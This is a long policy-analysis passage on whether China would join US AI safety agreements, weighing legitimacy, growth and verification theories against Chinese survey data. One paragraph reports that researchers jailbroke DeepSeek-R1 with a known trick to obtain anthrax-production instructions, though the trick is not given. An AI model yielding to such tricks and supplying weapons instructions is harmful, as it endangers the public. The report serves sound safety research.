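AI could also damage the results it is supposed to improve. Di expects AI to destroy jobs without creating enough new ones, because robots will build and maintain other robots. Cars, by contrast, put coachmen out of work but created far more jobs for drivers. Di thinks that in China, science and engineering graduates will suffer most and having a job may become a privilege. The worry is fairly common among Chinese academics. *The Development and Application of AI Technology* (Yao and Qiu, 2025), first published in a labour newspaper, lists imbalances in employment among the three main challenges of spreading AI through society.

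If Di is right, the economy could grow while graduates stayed at home without work, and the Party would get little credit for the growth. That seriously weakens the assumption that more AI means more legitimacy. It gives Beijing less reason to want a cap, because existing models can already do many people's jobs. Beijing could order Chinese offices to slow their use of AI and still train larger models. It would want foreign restraint only if Chinese companies that kept their workers were losing business to foreign companies that did not keep theirs. So far the official remedy is milder than a domestic order or a call for foreign restraint. In the AI Plus document, the State Council told officials to train people in AI skills and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs.

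A better objection is that Chinese companies have kept advancing under strict rules, including a requirement to satisfy censors before launching a product. Qi cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. *Global Times* has an interest in a small gap, and a difference in test scores cannot be converted precisely into months. Cai points out that the developers of Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, admitted that it trailed the best American systems. Even so, the record of these companies shows that regulation and progress are compatible.

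But censoring a model reduces its capability only a little, and protection against dangerous uses has lagged behind. China Media Project researchers used a simple, well-known trick to get DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model at the time, to give accurate instructions for producing anthrax. OpenAI closed their accounts after they tried a single prompt of this kind. Better protection would also conflict with Beijing's support for open models, whose safeguards are especially hard to maintain because anyone can download and alter the models. The companies' success is good evidence that Beijing can impose light safety rules without hurting growth, but very weak evidence that it can do the same with more burdensome ones.

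### From the incident channel to the compute cap

Cai's list of possible subjects for cooperation is close to what the second view predicts. Cai thinks the suitable subjects involve cross-border risks and do not require either side to open its most sensitive technology. Core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips and military uses are unlikely to become a focus soon.

An incident channel passes this test easily, and Beijing has already accepted one. After the Washington summit of September 2026, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a November dialogue on AI, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Wu saw no major breakthroughs. Both views predict this outcome equally well. The outcome also doesn't show what Xi would have refused, because Trump had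 dismissed calls for a slowdown less than two weeks earlier, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". If the second view is right, Beijing will staff the channel but say little on it that would embarrass a Chinese company.

On this view, Beijing would also sign and keep a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons, which Cai considers the most urgent subject, because the pledge would not slow growth. It would want vaguer wording for other military decisions, where faster AI might bring an advantage, and it would not show foreigners its command software.

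This view predicts a limited exchange on model testing. Cai thinks the two countries could develop common methods for checking whether a model makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or whether an agent departs from the goals people gave it. Chinese officials would share general methods but withhold the results and techniques that reveal the most about their best models.

Beijing would probably sign shared red lines as long as they remained general, since a statement against AI escaping human control requires no sacrifice. A numerical threshold could seriously harm growth or national strength if it obliged a leading company to halt a project, or to keep a model off the internet when China is promoting open release. If Beijing accepted such a threshold, then under the second view its reports would be late or incomplete whenever a favoured company crossed it.

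If the second view is right, China would probably reject a compute cap with inspections. A government devoted to growth might still sign a cap so high that only American companies reached it, or one that came with access to better chips. Either would help Chinese developers catch up, but Beijing would still resist foreign inspectors. If China accepted a cap that stopped a training run its own companies were ready to begin, that would be strong evidence against this view.

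## The third view: security interests, outside pressure and status explain more than legitimacy

Holders of the third view doubt that the Party's standing at home decides what China will promise abroad, which the first two views both assume despite their opposite forecasts. They think an analyst could forecast Beijing's conduct at least as well without knowing how the Party justifies its rule, by asking what inspectors would see, how much a treaty would require and who was pressing China to sign.

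### A theory that fits every outcome

If Beijing signed a strict compute cap, a legitimacy theorist could say the Party feared public anger after an AI disaster, and if Beijing refused, the same theorist could say the Party needed the growth. Because legitimacy can explain either decision equally well, it doesn't help a negotiator predict which one Beijing will make.

Xavier Marquez's *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* (2015) argues more generally that the concept of legitimacy can't explain why political orders last or collapse, though it may be useful in ordinary political talk. Where legitimacy seems to explain something, the term obscures several different and often inconsistent explanations. For example, a Chinese citizen might obey out of gratitude for growth, fear of the police or the lack of any alternative, and an AI disaster would weaken the gratitude but not the fear.

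*“It's Not The Economy, Stupid!”*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, restates a version of the charge about China. In this version, the Party does not deliver what it claims to, yet its control of society is as strong as ever, so legitimacy fails to explain China's stability. The essay replies that this argument refutes only the claim that rising incomes produce support, and that legitimacy is a broader concept. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the Party can rely on nationalism when growth fails, and on ideology when nationalism fails, then no economic news could count against the theory.

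A testable prediction has to specify the commitment, Beijing's expected response and the conditions before talks begin. One such prediction concerns publicity. If legitimacy depends on what the Chinese public believes, Beijing should be more willing to accept a confidential visit by foreign inspectors than a televised one. If the obstacle is military secrecy, publicity should make little difference, because the inspectors would see the same things either way. A theorist who thinks legitimacy depends mainly on the Party elite's beliefs would have to say so in advance, since the elite would know about both visits.

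Another test is whether elected governments refuse the same inspections for the same reasons. If they do, the way the Party justifies its rule can't explain much of China's refusal.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Elected governments have refused such inspections, and the best account of why is Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). It argues that rivals who spend heavily on weapons often fail to agree to limits that would save them money because the inspections would reveal too much. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation, but a state can calm that fear by letting the other side inspect. Inspections have to be intrusive enough to catch cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Under their security requirement, the same inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and use what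 it has learned.

Some made-up numbers show how the two requirements can clash. Suppose the United States and China agree on a compute cap, and the agreement is worth 20 points more to China than having none. China could secretly train a forbidden model at a cost of 2 points. The attempt has an even chance of producing a decisive system, which would end the agreement but leave China 40 points better off than if there had never been one. If the attempt fails, the Americans detect it with probability p and cancel the agreement. Otherwise China keeps its 20 points. The value of cheating is then:

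0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (1 − p) × 20 − 2 = 28 − 10p

Honesty is worth 20 points, so the Americans need at least an 80 per cent chance of catching a failed attempt (p ≥ 0.8) to remove the advantage of cheating.

Suppose that satellites and spies give them a 40 per cent chance of detecting cheating, and inspectors have to supply the rest. While the inspectors look for forbidden training runs, they also learn about Chinese chips, software and military customers. Say that each extra ten percentage points of detection gives Washington secrets worth 4 points if it abandons the agreement and uses them against China. Reaching 80 per cent would give it secrets worth 16 points. If the agreement is worth only 10 points to Washington, it would do better to leave with the secrets. Beijing can foresee this, so it would allow only enough inspection to raise detection to 65 per cent, where the secrets are worth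 exactly 10 points. That is too low to deter cheating, so the two governments end up with no agreement even though both would have gained from one.

Better satellites could save the deal. If they raised detection from outside to 60 per cent, inspectors would have to add only 20 percentage points, the secrets would be worth 8, and Washington would prefer to stay in it. Coe and Vaynman's own model runs over many rounds and lets the inspected state expel the inspectors before it cheats, but its results come from the same conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. The calculation does not depend on why Chinese people accept the Party's rule.

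Their historical cases support this. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how depleted its stocks of war material were, and ministers worried that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to police a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, then decided it could not accept its own proposal. Both countries were democracies with a free press, so when Chinese officials refuse inspectors, they may be doing what most governments would do in their place.

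The missile talks eventually succeeded because the negotiators found a less revealing way to check compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American inspectors monitored a Soviet missile factory with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. An AI equivalent might be a device that reports how much computation a cluster of chips has done but not what it computed.

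AI is a hard case under this theory. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive where the forbidden activity looks like a civilian one, and more dangerous to the inspected state where the government keeps many secrets. A data centre training a forbidden model looks from outside much like one that serves an online shop. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) adds that governments do not want to lose valuable civilian uses of a technology because of a military limit, and nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses. But commercial companies run many of China's large data centres, and Coe and Vaynman expect fewer secrets at sites that play no part in security. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed that logic, providing for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases. Beijing might accept a similar division for AI,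 though this would leave military sites as an obvious place to cheat.

Iraq makes it harder to use this theory as an argument against legitimacy. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The secrets he was protecting concerned his own survival in power. Coe and Vaynman also say that a closed state may want to hide corruption and dissent within its army or bureaucracy. Their theory explains very well why verification is hard for any government, but it doesn't specify what a particular government will treat as a dangerous secret, which domestic politics can help explain.

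### Good records on easy promises

A good record of keeping promises may be weak evidence that a government will keep harder ones. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) responds to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. It compares those scholars to a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She hears about as few wrong notes there as in a rival district that kept its funding, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and tend to choose ones that require little they would not have done anyway.

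The depth of a commitment is therefore what matters, and deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues imagine two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, each of which can punish cheating by suspending cooperation. A threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

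Some famous treaties look shallow by this measure. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases that people credit to the Montreal Protocol came before countries had ratified it.

For AI, this means that years of perfect Chinese compliance with an incident channel would be poor evidence of whether China would comply with a compute cap, because there is almost no reward for cheating on the channel and a large one for cheating on a cap. The obvious punishment for breaking a cap, a return to unrestricted development, might also come too late to hurt a country whose secret model had already put it ahead.

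Depth could become as hard to test as legitimacy if scholars decided afterwards that every treaty a state had kept must have been shallow. Downs and colleagues mostly avoid this by comparing a treaty's terms with the situation when states signed it, or with the trend before that, both of which anyone can record in advance. They are less strict about the INF Treaty, which required deep cuts but had little enforcement. They concede that it may be an exception, but then question how deep it was, because the Soviet system that would have kept the missiles soon collapsed.

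The two theories lead to different readings of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. Coe and Vaynman consider it a success that needed no inspectors, since spies could easily see a battleship under construction. Downs and colleagues call it the arms agreement with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was a fifth larger than Japan had announced, two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Both accounts can be right, because spies could count the ships but not weigh them. Remote detection has the same weakness, since satellites can help count data centres but cannot measure the computation inside them.

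### Reputation and the habits of diplomacy

Neither theory explains well why a state would sign a treaty that limits it and brings no military gain. Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008), a study of China in international security institutions, argues that China did this several times between 1980 and 2000. The book attributes this to socialization, in which newcomers take on the ways of a group they have joined. Socialization can work through imitation, sensitivity to praise and blame, or a real change of mind.

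David Ambrosetti (2010), who reviewed the book for a French journal, describes how imitation worked. When China joined the UN disarmament conference in Geneva around 1980, its diplomats had to produce the same kinds of technical papers as everyone else, so the foreign ministry built up a staff of arms control specialists. As the talks grew faster and more complex, these specialists took the lead in coordinating policy among the ministries, competing with the army and the nuclear weapons industry. By then many officials' careers depended on China staying in the talks.

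Johnston's evidence for the effect of praise and blame comes from two agreements that China signed in 1996, the nuclear test ban and tighter rules on landmines. Both went against the interests of the Chinese army, which wanted to complete its test programme and go on selling mines. But non-Western states had joined in condemning China's nuclear tests, and Chinese diplomats looked for compromises that would protect the country's image as a responsible great power. The army's losses matter to the argument because they suggest that the commitments had some depth.

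Other motives could also explain why China signed the test ban. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), says that China wanted to follow the world trend, needed a peaceful environment for economic development, and had already built an effective nuclear force. The first reason supports Johnston, the second supports performance legitimacy, and the third suggests that China gave up less than it appeared to. The signing alone doesn't show which mattered most. Ambrosetti also doubts that Johnston can separate reputation from power, because collective disapproval may rest on pressure from powerful states. Evan Medeiros, who studies Chinese nonproliferation policy, attributes much of the change in that policy to American pressure.

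Shame has not always worked on China, which refused to join the Ottawa Convention's total ban on anti-personnel mines and resisted foreign appeals over human rights. Campaign groups had helped drive the Ottawa talks outside the usual channels between governments, and Ambrosetti thinks this weakened the pressure they could exert. If the pattern holds for AI, Beijing will care more about criticism from developing countries at the United Nations than about an open letter from Western scientists or a demand from Washington.

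Concern for reputation can also produce weak agreements. *Deflective Cooperation*, an article on Cold War talks about conventional arms, argues that states create face-saving institutions when they feel social pressure to act but disagree about whether they should. A declaration of AI red lines without thresholds would serve that purpose. Status therefore explains what Beijing signs better than it explains what Beijing carries out. It gives even less reason to expect China to let others check its compliance, except where refusing inspectors would itself be embarrassing.

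### How much depends on one leader

The INF talks suggest that a change of leader can alter a state's position even when the basis of its rule stays the same. The Soviet Union rejected intrusive inspections in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983. In the second round, after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the leadership decided that the army was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and it overruled the generals. The Soviet Communist Party still justified its rule in much the same way. But the Americans had also reduced their demands by then, so the change of leader doesn't fully explain the shift.

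Xi Jinping has comparable power to overrule the army and the ministries. If he came to believe that advanced AI might escape human control, that belief could matter more than public opinion about growth. Vaynman has since made a related argument, in a book summarised by New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. On that argument, Xi's long tenure may block one route to an agreement until his eventual succession.

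However, explaining a decision by what Xi wanted is as flexible as explaining it by legitimacy. The explanation is useful only if analysts can say beforehand what Xi wants, and he has called for both human control of AI and faster development.

### AI safety in parallel

If security interests make binding agreements so difficult, governments can still look for safety measures that don't require them. Matt Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for the sake of its own national security, whatever the other does. Sheehan thinks that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, and that the most important decisions will be domestic and based on national and political self-interest.

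Talks between the two governments could support this work by making each side better at safety, chiefly through sharing ways to test whether a model can, for example, design new pathogens or evade its operators. Because some of this knowledge also helps developers build more capable models, Sheehan would favour methods that add much more safety than capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

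The talks would also show each side what the other is doing. Without any information, leaders in both capitals will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win. Sheehan does not expect American officials to trust Chinese assurances. But specialists can usually tell, after enough questioning, whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. This requires no inspections, but it provides evidence only of competence, which is much weaker than proof of compliance.

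Sheehan rejects offering China looser chip export controls in return for more work on safety, arguing that half-hearted safety work will fail. This is persuasive for testing, where a reluctant laboratory can easily run the tests without looking hard for problems, but less so for a compute cap. If outsiders could verify the cap, it would not matter whether Beijing had accepted it out of conviction or to get better chips.

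Self-interest is also a weaker motive when the harm falls mainly on other countries. A government acting alone has good reason to stop a model from attacking its own power grid, but less reason to stop foreigners from misusing a model its companies have released for anyone to download. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

### The reply that interests begin at home

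Legitimacy theorists can accept most of this evidence and still object that "security interest" needs explaining, because a state's borders and weapons do not determine what its leaders most fear losing. Taiwan matters in Chinese policy for its military value, but also in large part because the Party claims to have reunited the country. *A World Safe for Autocracy*, a report from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), describes a forthcoming book in which Jessica Chen Weiss examines how domestic politics and the regime's insecurity shape China's ambitions abroad. Sheehan's phrase about national and political self-interest is compatible with this argument.

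The theorists can also answer the charge that their theory fits any outcome. In *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, Weiss and Wallace describe a issue's centrality, which varies from issue to issue and which researchers could rate before negotiations start. Two people working separately could score each proposed commitment from the same domestic evidence and record whether the draft protected the Party's control or put it at risk. Publishing the scores before the talks would prevent anyone from adjusting them to fit the result.

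This would work better for some promises than for others. Raters would probably agree that a visit by foreign inspectors exposes the Party. They might well disagree about a compute cap, which would limit a source of growth but also a technology the Party may fear losing control of. The theory would then give the least clear prediction about the promise that would restrict China most.

An exchange of model tests would distinguish the legitimacy explanation more clearly from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off theory. The question banks that Chinese developers use to check a chatbot's political answers matter a great deal to the Party's control but contain few military secrets. Tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons matter less to that control, but they contain knowledge that a rival could misuse. If Beijing shared the biological tests and guarded the political questions, legitimacy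 would explain the choice better than military secrecy. The opposite choice would support the trade-off theory.

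## What public support for the Party rests on, and how well it is measured

People who expect Beijing to cooperate on AI safety and people who expect it to put growth first both assume that citizens would support the Party less if it stopped delivering results. Surveys can test this assumption, although respondents in China may not answer candidly if they worry that the authorities will see their answers.

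### Thirteen years of approval surveys

The longest independent series comes from the Ash Center at Harvard. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports eight waves of face-to-face interviews that a Chinese polling company conducted with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. Respondents rated four levels of government from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied), and the table gives the percentage who chose 3 or 4 in selected years.

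| Level of government | 2003 | 2009 | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 95.9 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 74.8 | 71.8 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 54.8 | 70.2 |

Chinese citizens are most satisfied with the central government and less satisfied with each level below it, the reverse of the usual American pattern. Central leaders can therefore expect county or provincial officials to take much of the blame for a failure, as they largely did after SARS.

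Between 2009 and 2016, the share who were *very* satisfied with the central government fell from 45 to 32 per cent, while overall satisfaction barely changed. Satisfaction with township governments rose 15 points between the last two waves, a suspiciously large jump for such a short time. The surveys also left out migrants and ended before the property slump and the pandemic.

### Hiding the answer in a count

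People who fear the authorities have reason to hide discontent from an interviewer. A list experiment gets around this by asking respondents only how many items on a list they agree with, not which ones. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups and show both the same harmless items, but add a sensitive item to one group's list. Because the groups are random, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive item.

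Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, used the method in an online survey of 1,602 Chinese adults in the spring of 2018. They asked one group how many of these they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Another group saw the same four plus the central government. Suppose the first group's average was 2.10 and the second group's was 2.87 (made-up averages, chosen to come out close to the real result). The calculation is then:

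2.87 − 2.10 = 0.77

About 77 per cent of people would trust the central government. Respondents said only how many groups on a list they trusted, so someone who answered "three" might have meant neighbours, colleagues and the police, and nobody could prove otherwise. Including drug users on the list helps because hardly anyone trusts them, so few people will reveal their individual answers by trusting every group.

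The list estimate was 76.7 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent when Nicholson and Huang asked directly. Concealing individual answers makes the estimate less precise. With about 530 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their counts, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points either way, compared with under 2 for a direct question put to everyone. Weighting the sample to match the population widens the margin further. Trust in local government was 67 per cent by list and 72.3 per cent by direct question, but the list figure's uncertainty range extended below 50 per cent.

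Other researchers have found both smaller and larger gaps. Nicholson and Huang cite Wenfang Tang, who found a 4-point gap in a national face-to-face survey in 2012–13, and Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, who found a 25-point gap in an online survey published in 2019. The surveys' methods explain part of the difference. An outsider could check some of Tang's harmless statements, such as one about attending a sports match every week, and people interviewed in person sometimes count on their fingers in front of the interviewer. Robinson and Tannenberg's respondents were younger, richer and better educated than the country as a whole.

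Two further online surveys, in June and November 2020, found gaps between direct answers and list estimates that were at least as large. Each survey had about 2,000 respondents, with quotas matched to the census. Around 94 per cent supported Xi's leadership when asked directly, while the list estimates were between 65 and 70 per cent. Agreement that China's system of government is best fell from between 85 and 89 per cent to just over 50. When asked directly, only 8 per cent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as their reason, but the list method estimated that fear of repression kept nearly 40 per cent of respondents from protesting. The researchers treat their estimates of support as upper limits, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either.

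A majority therefore probably supports the Party, though a much smaller one than direct questions suggest. The fear figure supports Marquez's complaint that talk of legitimacy obscures several different reasons people obey.

The 2018 removal of the presidential term limit is more informative about treaties than general trust is. Nicholson and Huang asked about the change just after the legislature approved it. Among respondents who took a side, 59.6 per cent said they supported the removal, but estimated support was about 37 per cent in a list experiment, which conceals individual answers. The margin of error was wide enough to include a majority. Still, the leadership made an important constitutional change without clear majority support, and has kept it.

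### What moves support

Surveys that overstate support for the Party can still show changes in it. If fear raises everyone's answers by roughly the same amount at all times, a fall in reported satisfaction means that people have become less satisfied.

In *Pollution Lowers Support for China's Regime*, Alkon and Wang (2018) surveyed Beijing residents daily for eight weeks in 2015. Smog varies for reasons unrelated to anyone's politics, so comparing answers from polluted and clean days comes close to an experiment. On polluted days, people were less satisfied with both the central and the local government and wanted more oversight of officials. The authorities deliberately cut pollution during part of the survey, and their ratings improved.

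The effect of air quality on support is the best causal evidence that the government's results affect support. Fear can't easily explain why people report more support when the air is clear, since clear air gives them no more reason to be afraid of the police. But satisfaction that changes with air quality may be fairly shallow, and a brief drop in it is far from a threat to the regime.

The effect may also be small. In a separate survey in June 2016, Cunningham and colleagues found that a one-point drop in perceived air quality, on a ten-point scale, was associated with only a 0.08-point drop in satisfaction with local environmental governance, on a four-point scale. Personal harm mattered much more for protest. Of those who thought pollution had damaged their own or their family's health, 31 per cent said they would definitely join a protest, compared with 13 per cent of other respondents.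 If AI follows the same pattern, warnings about future systems will leave most people unmoved, but people will be much more likely to protest if an accident injures their relatives.

The Ash Center surveys give some evidence of how a technological disaster affects public support. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, causing an outcry on social media, and the next wave of interviews began two months later. The share of people who considered local officials clean had fallen from 42.7 per cent in 2009 to 35.4 per cent, and satisfaction with the central government had fallen by four points, to 91.8 per cent. Corruption scandals at the central bank and the Chinese Red Cross broke that same summer, so the crash can't explain all of the decline. Even with the scandals, the central government lost little support, and China went on to build the world's largest high-speed rail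 network. This suggests that a single AI accident would have to be much worse than Wenzhou to endanger the Party. A chatbot scandal would not be severe enough, but an accident that killed thousands of people might be.

Slow disappointment may do more damage. *Is It Me or the Economic System?*, by Mazzocco and Kennedy, presents surveys by Martin Whyte, Scott Rozelle, Michael Alisky and others on why people think some Chinese are rich and others poor. In 2004, 62 per cent agreed that effort is always rewarded in China, but by 2023 only 28 per cent did. The share who blamed poverty on a lack of ability halved after 2014, to 31 per cent, and unequal opportunity became the most common explanation. *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, the academic article on the same surveys, adds that people had become less hopeful about their future incomes.

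Some of that fall may come from a change of method. Whyte's teams interviewed about 2,500 to 3,300 people in person in each of the earlier rounds, whereas the 2023 surveys reached between 7,500 and 13,000 through an app, where people may be franker. But a drop of 34 points is too large to attribute to the app alone without better evidence. The 2023 surveys also followed a year of harsh lockdowns, and in *China from the Ground Up*, Liu and Guang conclude from sixteen waves of surveys that the handling of COVID seems to have seriously hurt the Party's legitimacy. In *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, Dong, Kafura and colleagues found a more cheerful public in the spring of 2025. That is compatible with the 2023 results, since a person can expect the national economy to do well and still think the rewards go to people with connections.

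Even so, Whyte and his colleagues do not expect major instability, because they think disappointed people are more likely to work less hard, stay quiet or leave the country than to challenge the government. People did challenge it in November 2022, when they protested against lockdowns, and Beijing dropped most of its COVID restrictions within two weeks. But officials were already struggling to contain the virus, and the restrictions affected the protesters' daily lives more directly than an AI treaty would affect most people.

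### Tough talk followed by restraint

A leader who accepts limits on AI might look weak towards the United States. The closest evidence on how much public support this would lose comes from experiments on territorial disputes. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). They gave Chinese respondents different versions of what the government had said and done in a dispute, then asked how well it had performed. One experiment described a hypothetical crisis, and the other selectively reminded respondents of recent events.

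Respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force. Vague threats reduced disapproval, and respondents approved of them even when the government did not act. Approval of restraint also rose when the government justified it by promising future success, or when it recalled past injustice by foreign powers.

That last result complicates the argument that memories of the "century of humiliation" make foreign inspections impossible. The same memories can help a government justify patience. Officials could present a compute cap as a way to stop the Americans from extending their lead while China builds its own chips, and the experiments suggest that many people would accept this explanation. It would be much harder to defend if Xi had already sworn in public that no foreigner would ever enter a Chinese data centre.

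In experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that empty threats and empty commitments both drew substantial disapproval, because respondents worried about China's international reputation. Weiss and Dafoe found more tolerance for bluster, and the difference may be due to how specific the threats were. The finding on commitments is more useful for a treaty. It suggests that the government would also lose public approval by backing out of a public promise, which gives Beijing a small additional reason to keep an agreement it has announced, at least where citizens would learn of a breach.

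None of these respondents was judging an arms control treaty, and a limit on computation may not engage national pride as a dispute over islands does. Relations with Washington could make an AI deal more sensitive than its contents alone would. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) covers a survey of 2,506 mainland adults from late October 2025 to early January 2026, in which respondents opposed backing down in the trade war. An agreement would start at a disadvantage with these people if it looked like an American demand, but might not if it looked like a Chinese initiative.

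### Opinion on AI

Zilan Qian, writing in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, doubts that the surveys usually taken to show Chinese enthusiasm for AI really measure it. In Stanford's AI Index, which Qian cites, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45 per cent of Americans. But state companies had laid off more than 24 million workers by the end of 1999, and many Chinese people learned from this that those who miss a change get no second chance. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality. Someone rushing to install an AI agent may be excited or frightened, and we can't tell which from their answer to a question about AI's benefits and drawbacks.

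If Qian is right, polls overstate how angry people would be about limits on AI. Someone who uses AI because everyone else does might be relieved if everyone had to slow down. This is speculation, but it is at least as plausible as reading the Stanford figure as support for faster development.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked more directly about regulation. They surveyed 2,036 people in China in December 2025, along with about 2,000 in each of six other countries. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country surveyed that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 on a scale from 1 to 7. This ranking is limited evidence that Chinese support for regulation is stronger, because Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings than the others to every proposal they saw. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute that pattern mostly to different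 habits in using rating scales.

Their main experiment avoids this problem by making respondents choose between two proposals at a time. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Researchers can estimate how much each feature matters by comparing how often people picked proposals with and without it.

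Across all seven countries, a proposal was about 12 percentage points more likely to be picked if it favoured safety over innovation. In China the effect was in the same direction but much weaker, and it was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.072, meaning a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7 times in 100 if people had no preference). It is significant if the sample is left unweighted. The Chinese public probably leans slightly towards safety, but this is weak evidence that popular fear will push Beijing into an agreement.

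Chinese respondents had clearer preferences on the other two features. They wanted governments rather than companies to write the rules, and they preferred national rules to international ones. People in five of the other countries preferred international rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese preferences match what Beijing already does, so they could reflect years of official messaging as much as independent judgement. Either way, the leadership would face little popular pressure to give up control over its own AI policy for an international agreement.

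Elite opinion may matter more. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, published a survey of 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, many of whom will go on to influential jobs. In it, 85 per cent agreed that the government should regulate AI. But someone can want their own government to regulate AI and still oppose any treaty. In the seven-country sample as a whole, Lundgren and Tallberg found that well-off, highly educated professionals favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people.

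### Citizens' views and leaders' guesses about them

The evidence supports the claim that the government's performance affects how Chinese people rate it, but not that those ratings could decide whether an AI agreement succeeds. Most people have no settled opinion on compute caps, and the government controls much of what they would hear about one. They also couldn't see whether a laboratory was obeying a cap, so public opinion can do little to enforce compliance. It could matter more for whether leaders accept an agreement, if their explicit vows had left them little room to compromise, and for verification, if foreign inspectors appeared on the evening news.

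Leaders' beliefs about public opinion probably matter more than public opinion itself. In the early 2000s, for example, some of China's leaders, like many foreign observers, worried that the people left behind by growth would turn against the Party. After 2003 Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao expanded the social safety net, and between 2006 and 2011 health insurance coverage rose from 43 to 95 per cent of the population, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Yet Whyte's surveys from 2004 show that most people then blamed poverty on a lack of ability or effort and thought hard work was rewarded. Fear of unrest seems to have helped produce a costly policy while the public was fairly content with the system.

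Leaders can also misjudge public support. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea of "preference falsification", in which people hide their real views out of fear, to explain why the Soviet Union declined so fast. A government that frightens people into praising it loses a reliable way to find out what they think. Xi's pollsters face the same problem as foreign academics, and perhaps a worse one, because respondents have more reason to flatter them. An insecure leadership could treat a harmless inspection as dangerous, or be surprised by public anger over an AI accident that it thought it could contain.

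Forecasts based on public opinion should therefore be less certain than either the hopeful or the pessimistic account of Beijing implies. Leaders' beliefs are even harder to measure than the public's.

Better data would help with both problems. For the public, researchers could run a list experiment with three groups, all of which would see the same harmless items. One group's list would also include an AI agreement with foreign inspectors, and another's would include the same agreement without them. About 1,300 people in each group, or 3,900 in all, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference in support between the two agreements, if counts vary as much as in the earlier example. The 2023 surveys on inequality were two to three times that size, so finding enough respondents would be easier than getting permission to ask the question. Researchers could also vary whether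 Chinese inspectors would visit American sites in return, and repeat the survey after a serious AI incident.

The most useful evidence about the leadership would be the confidential reports on public opinion that officials send to their superiors, and the instructions censors receive when an AI agreement is announced. If officials warned of nationalist anger and the leadership then hardened its position on inspectors, public opinion would have mattered even if the anger was imaginary. If the leadership hardened its position before any such warning, or without one, something else would have to explain the change.

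## Nonproliferation and arms control: what China joined, kept and refused

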